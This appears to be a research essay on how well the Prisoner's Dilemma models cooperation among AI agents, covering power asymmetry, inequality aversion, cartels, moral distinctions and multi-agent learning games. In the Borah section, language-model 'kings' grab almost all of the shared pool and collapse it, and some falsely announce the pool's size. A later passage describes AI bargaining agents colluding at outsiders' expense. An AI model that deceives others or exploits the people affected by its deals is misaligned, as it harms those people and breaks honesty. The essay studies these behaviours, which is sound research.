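Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested how language models behave when power is unequal. The design follows a 2011 experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, who found that giving one person more power could ruin cooperation in groups of four.

In Borah's version, four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, an agent can take up to $30, in steps of $3. It earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what is left in the pool after everyone has taken. The remainder then doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but if less than $12 remains, the pool collapses for good. Taking $3 earns an agent $1 and costs each of the four agents, itself included, 75 cents. The agent therefore makes a net gain of 25 cents while the group loses $2, before counting the lost growth.

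Borah compared four arrangements. In the first, all four agents were equal and chose at the same time. In the second, a "boss" had the same limit as the three "workers" but chose after seeing what they had taken. In the third, a "king" also chose last but could take everything that was left. In the fourth, the king alone saw the size of the pool and announced it to the "peasants", truthfully or not. Borah ran each arrangement five times per model. For six of the eleven models, the table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

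| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all eleven models, this survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. The boss is the most informative case for the assumption of simultaneous choice because, apart from the job titles in the prompt, a boss differs from a worker only in choosing last. With that change, GPT-4o mini went from five successes to five failures.

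A selfish king should have preserved the pool, so selfishness brought on by power does not explain what the models did. Suppose the peasants take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who takes all of it earns $25 and ends the game. A king who takes $15 earns $20 for the round and leaves $60, which doubles back to $120. If he does this for 11 rounds and takes everything in the twelfth, he earns $245. GPT-4o mini's kings took 96% of what was left on average, and the pool never lasted beyond the first round, so both they and the peasants lost their future earnings. The models also answered at least 92% of separate questions about this trade-off correctly, so they could recognise the better plan when asked.

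Survival isn't good evidence of concern for the peasants either. In the successful runs that Borah describes for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share, as a patient, selfish king would.

### What the players know

The king who can lie also removes the assumption that everyone knows the payoffs. Even peasants who know the truth have no way to stop him. o4-mini detected every false announcement in a separate test, but its pools lasted only 1.2 rounds on average whether or not the king could lie.

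A selfish player can ignore the partner's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but players who want to cooperate with cooperators need to know them, and even a small mistake can mislead them. *Game theory analysis when playing the wrong game* (2023) covers all 78 games and matrices in which two neighbouring ranks are swapped. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, swapping a player's top two ranks gives that player the preferences of the Stag Hunt, and swapping the bottom two gives those of Chicken. Swapping the middle two makes the player prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Someone who makes one such mistake about a partner may suspect greed when the partner is only afraid, or offer cooperation to a partner who doesn't want it.

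### When equality rewards defection

A dislike of inequality can make agents cooperate, as it did among the equal learners described earlier. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows that this dislike can have the opposite effect when the players start out unequal. In the paper's example, two prisoners face the usual choice, but one has a prior conviction that adds five years to every sentence. Each year in prison counts as −1.

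| | Repeat offender cooperates | Repeat offender defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First offender cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First offender defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, since each prisoner saves a year by defecting and both do better if both cooperate. Suppose they also dislike inequality. The repeat offender always serves longer than the first offender. He narrows the gap by three years if he defects, whatever she does (from five years to two if she cooperates), so his dislike of inequality gives him another reason to defect. Cooperating adds a year to her sentence but also narrows the gap by three years. If she minds each year of advantage more than a third as much as a year in prison, she cooperates whatever he does, and he exploits her every time. Between equals, the same threshold of 1/3 would apply to both prisoners, and above it each would prefer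 mutual cooperation to exploiting the other.

Demir and colleagues propose comparing each agent's outcome with the other outcomes possible for that agent. They rescale each prisoner's outcomes so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1. Mutual cooperation is then worth 2/3 to both and mutual defection 1/3 to both, while exploitation gives one prisoner 1 and the other 0, so it is again the unfair outcome. They also give agents with more influence a stronger social motive, and let agents estimate how others are doing from what they see and what nearby agents tell them.

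One experiment tested all these changes together on learning programs. In the game Coins, a red agent and a blue agent collect coins of both colours. The red agent loses points when the blue agent takes a red coin, and vice versa. One agent earned 1.5 points per coin and the other 0.5. Purely selfish learners took every coin they could reach and ended with about zero points on average. Learners with the ordinary dislike of inequality did somewhat better, and those with the revised version learned to take only coins of their own colour.

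The harm was clearer in Harvest, where ten agents pick apples that regrow only if other apples remain nearby, and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival. Half of the agents earned three times as much per apple as the rest. With one common form of inequality aversion, the poorer agents lost so much reward for being behind that they stopped moving. With a related method, they appeared to aim their beams at the richer agents, which reduced the gap without getting anyone more apples. The revised methods removed both problems.

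Rescaling raises a moral problem, however, because it treats the original inequality as acceptable. That may be fair for the repeat offender if he deserves the extra years, but nothing the poorer apple pickers did explains why they earned a third as much. After rescaling, a rich agent and a poor one count as equally well off if each is halfway up its own range. A low-paid worker might reasonably reject that comparison. Giving advantaged agents a stronger social motive partly answers this objection, although the researchers had to set the motive's strength by hand.

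Experiments with people also suggest that inequality makes cooperation harder. Demir and colleagues cite several that found less cooperation in unequal games, though who stopped cooperating varied. In some it was mainly the disadvantaged players, and in one it was the players with higher rewards.

### Walking away

A player who has only two moves and expects the other to defect must either become a victim or do what a wrongdoer would do. In life, people often have a third option, such as refusing the deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "optional" Prisoner's Dilemma, in which either player can opt out and both then get a payoff between P and R.

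Suppose that opting out gives a payoff of 2 in the standard matrix, and that the partner, if willing to play, cooperates with probability p. The expected payoff is 3p for cooperating and 1 + 3p for defecting. A selfish player defects when p is above 1/3 and otherwise opts out. A player who refuses to exploit anyone cooperates when p is above 2/3 and otherwise opts out, so she never has to defect to protect herself. Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because either player could raise her payoff from 1 to 2 by opting out.

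Defecting in this game is also much stronger evidence of an attempt to exploit the other player, since someone who was merely afraid could have left. Inferring exploitation is unsafe when a language model defects in a two-move game, where it has no option to leave.

### People outside the game

Price-fixing shows why people outside the game matter, because the firms cooperate at their customers' expense. *Oligopoly as a Socially Embedded Dilemma* (Engel and Zhurakhovska, 2011) models competition between firms as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which firms cooperate by charging the monopoly price and defect by undercutting each other.

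Suppose two firms have the standard payoffs, and their customers lose 6 when both keep their prices high. If either firm undercuts the other, customers can buy from that firm and lose nothing.

| Firms' choices | Firms' total | Customers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep prices high (cooperate) | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| One undercuts | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both undercut (defect) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The firms' dilemma is unchanged, but mutual cooperation is now the worst outcome overall. It is worse than mutual defection whenever outsiders lose more than 4, but the two-player matrix doesn't show outsiders' losses. Price-fixing also harms people who stop buying because of the price, and no firm gains from that loss. Almost all legal systems forbid cartels.

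People in experiments take outsiders into account. *Oligopoly as a Socially Embedded Dilemma* used a neutral matrix that didn't mention firms, to stop participants from relying on what they knew about competition law. A later paper by Engel and Zhurakhovska (2014), *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities*, found that harm to outsiders significantly reduced conditional cooperation among insiders.

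*Conspiracy against the Public*, which reports an experiment on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with and without harm to others, sets out two opposing predictions. If people care about everyone's payoffs, harm to outsiders should make collusion harder to sustain. But if they care about loyalty to their own group, they may cooperate more closely when outsiders would gain from a breakdown in cooperation. The 2014 result supports the first prediction, at least for strangers in a laboratory, who have weaker ties than colleagues who have worked together for years.

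AI agents that bargain for their users could face the same choice between loyalty and harm to others. The Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) describes a project by the psychologists Sydney Levine and Michael Muthukrishna on agents that might serve their own users faithfully but, like a cartel, strike deals at everyone else's expense. The psychologists plan to judge the norms that agents settle on by explicit standards of fairness, such as whether the people affected could agree to them. By that standard, the customers' objection would count against the cartel even if they lost only 3 and cooperation produced the higher total payoff.

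### Kinds of act

Customers are easy to add to the matrix because their losses are payoffs, but some moral distinctions are not about payoffs. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a runaway train that will kill one person unless a bystander switches it to another track, where it will kill a different person. A game tree for this case has two branches with one death on each, and "switch" and "do nothing" are only labels. Many people think killing someone is very different from allowing someone to die, but the tree can't represent that difference.

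The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same limitation. A robber defects by testifying against his accomplice, while Rose defects in the exchange of caps by keeping her own. Both games have the same structure, although the robber harms his accomplice and Rose only fails to help the other player.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest marking one option at each decision as "passive". That would work for the train, but it isn't always clear which option to mark. If a program has written a harmful email and scheduled it for noon, letting it go out is passive in one sense, but the program is also the one that scheduled it, so whoever adds the label has to settle the moral question first.

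They also argue that the past matters in ways a game's final payoffs cannot capture. Betrayal means taking advantage of someone who knowingly gave you the power to help or harm them. If an experimenter, rather than the truster, gives the trustee the choice between 3 each and 4 for himself, the possible payoffs are the same. Taking the 4 may still be selfish, but it doesn't betray anyone's trust.

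In 2008, Conitzer and two colleagues proposed a way to include this. Their method solves the game for selfish players, changes the players' preferences based on the solution, and solves the game again. In the trust game above, selfish players get 1 each because the truster stays out. With the changed preferences, the trustee wants her to get at least the 1 she would have had by staying out, provided that he gets at least 1 himself. Betrayal would leave her with 0, so he honours her trust, and she can safely trust him. The method thus produces a duty not to make people worse off for having trusted you.

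However, the method does not protect the elderly father. The selfish solution of his daughter's game gives him a payoff of 0, so any treatment of him meets the standard. As published, the method also covers only two players who can see everything that has happened so far.

What someone deserves may depend on events outside the game, such as an earlier crime. People's moral judgements may also change with the wording or order of the cases. Conitzer and colleagues note that a machine meant to predict human judgements should copy these effects, while one meant to judge consistently should avoid them. According to the Centre for Human Progress, four leading AI models changed between 0% and 22% of their moral judgements when the same considerations came in a different order.

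As an alternative to extending game theory, Conitzer and colleagues suggest training a program on people's moral judgements of many cases, with each case described by features such as harm, fault and broken promises. Using the output of a game-theoretic rule as one of the features could combine the two approaches.

### Motives and rising costs

A single choice also reveals little about why an agent made it. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) describes a charity volunteer who may want to help or may want to impress a date. If the volunteer leaves when the date goes home, the motive becomes clearer. The paper proposes testing artificial agents similarly, by making them give up more and more to do a good action. Psychologists who study animals use the same idea when they make a rat press a lever 2, 4, 8 and then 16 times for successive rewards,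 and record when it stops.

Mao and colleagues built a simulated world with a tall agent and a short one. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and eat any of it. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit and can't reach the trees, so it needs the tall agent to pick yellow fruit and drop it. A desert separates the yellow fruit from the red. The tall agent finds nothing to eat while crossing, so it gives up more food to help when the desert is wider.

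The researchers trained three tall agents to dislike having more than the short one, with weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. As the desert widened, the agent with the highest weight kept helping more than the middle one, and the agent with the lowest weight stopped helping altogether. The test therefore recovered an order that the researchers had built in, which is a good sign for the test but reveals little about the agents that the researchers didn't already know.

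It also leaves open whether the persistent helper had a moral motive or was merely slow to adapt. Mao and colleagues therefore require a second measurement, which they did not carry out, of whether an agent persists with the moral action as the required sacrifice grows but gives up a morally neutral one. They doubt that their agents would pass, because the tall agents would probably have behaved the same way if the short agent had been removed. Even both measurements together would not establish a moral motive, since an obsessive agent can also persist despite large sacrifices, and a sensible moral agent will stop at some point.

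Researchers can use the Prisoner's Dilemma for this kind of test if they vary the payoffs. Under Bicchieri's formula, a norm follower who expects cooperation prefers to cooperate as long as the temptation payoff T is below 3 + 3k, where k measures how much she cares about the norm. A player with k = 2/3 prefers to defect once T passes 5, and a player with k = 1 once it passes 6. At the usual T of 4, both cooperate, so their choices don't show which of them cares more about the norm.

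### Cooperation as a skill

Cooperating in real life usually takes time and skill, whereas in a matrix game it is a single move that any player can make. Leibo and colleagues, whose apple-collecting programs appeared at the start of this report, argue that "cooperate" and "defect" describe whole courses of action, which they call policies. People can cooperate to different degrees, and they can notice what others are beginning to do and adjust while everyone is still acting. Leibo and colleagues call games with these features sequential social dilemmas.

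They also show how to recover a payoff matrix from such a game:

1. Train learning agents under different conditions, so that some become peaceful and others aggressive.
2. Choose cut-offs on a measure such as how often an agent fires its beam. Agents below the lower one count as cooperators, and agents above the higher one as defectors.
3. Let cooperators and defectors play each other in every combination.
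4. Average the points from many games to estimate R, S, T and P.
5. Check whether the four averages satisfy the conditions for a social dilemma.

In the apple game, most of the recovered dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. When both agents fire, they take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does, which is why P is greater than S. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are close when one catches it. Some versions also produced a Prisoner's Dilemma.

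Agents with larger neural networks, which can learn more complicated behaviour, defected more in the apple game and less in Wolfpack, a difference that no one could predict from the matrices alone. Aiming at a moving rival is harder than collecting apples peacefully, and coordinating with another wolf is harder than hunting alone. In both games, the larger network helped agents learn the harder policy. An agent may therefore be peaceful only because it lacks the skill to attack, or defect because it never learned how to cooperate.

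Patience helps to sustain cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but in both of these games, agents that gave more weight to later rewards defected more. In the apple game, this was probably because removing a rival brings no immediate points but means more apples later.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) later measured how strong the conflict is in such games. It lets agents agree to give away a fixed share of their rewards, and finds the largest share they can keep while still preferring to cooperate. Suppose each player in the standard matrix keeps a share s and gives the rest to the other. Mutual cooperation still gives each player 3 and mutual defection 1, but an exploiter now gets 4s and the victim 4(1 − s). Cooperation is better against both moves when s is below 3/4, so each player can keep up to three quarters.

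For longer games, the researchers had to find the limit by training agents, starting with selfish ones and increasing the shared portion of rewards in steps. In one seven-player game, the average total reward was 295 when agents kept 33% of their own rewards and 540 when they kept 29%. At 29%, an agent's own reward counts about two and a half times as much to it as any one other player's, compared with three times at the limit in the standard matrix. By this measure, the longer game is only slightly harder to resolve, though learning difficulties may account for part of the difference.

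### In defence of the simple game

A defender of the Prisoner's Dilemma can accept all of this and reply that the game isolates one conflict on purpose. If cooperation fails between fully informed equals whose choices harm nobody else, then inequality, ignorance and outside interests can't be the cause. A richer game could not establish this. The defence doesn't answer Northcott and Alexandrova, who object to using the game to explain particular events without checking that it fits. It also doesn't help a designer who trains an agent on the simple game and then deploys it among people with unequal power. Kuipers's warning about models that omit something important applies in that case.

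An unequal game can also be made symmetric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which both players choose a plan for each role, and a referee then assigns the roles at random. Suppose two players of the trust game will both trust if they move first, and have to decide only whether to honour trust as trustee. If both plan to honour it, each gets 3. If only one plans to betray, that player averages 3.5 (3 in one role and 4 in the other), while the other averages 1.5. If both plan to betray, each averages 2. Since 3.5 > 3 > 2 > 1.5, the choice between these plans is a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Homo moralis* needs a device like this in an unequal game, because asking what would happen if everyone did the same makes little sense when people have different moves.

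Assigning roles at random helps us judge which rules would be fair, but it doesn't describe most unequal relationships. The father will never manage his daughter's money, and a peasant in Borah's game never becomes king. Average scores also don't show who bears the loss. When both players plan to betray, each expects 2 points, but one ends up with 4 and the other with nothing.

The last defence of one-shot symmetric games is that richer games are harder to understand. Leibo and colleagues accept that a simpler model is preferable if it leads to the same conclusions, and base their argument on the results that differ. But a reader can check every claim about a two-by-two matrix by hand, while Leibo and colleagues' results depend on cut-offs for aggression, network size and millions of training steps. The cartel and boss examples avoid most of this difficulty. The first adds one group of people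 to the standard matrix, and the second changes little more than the order of play, so it is fairly clear in each case what made the difference.
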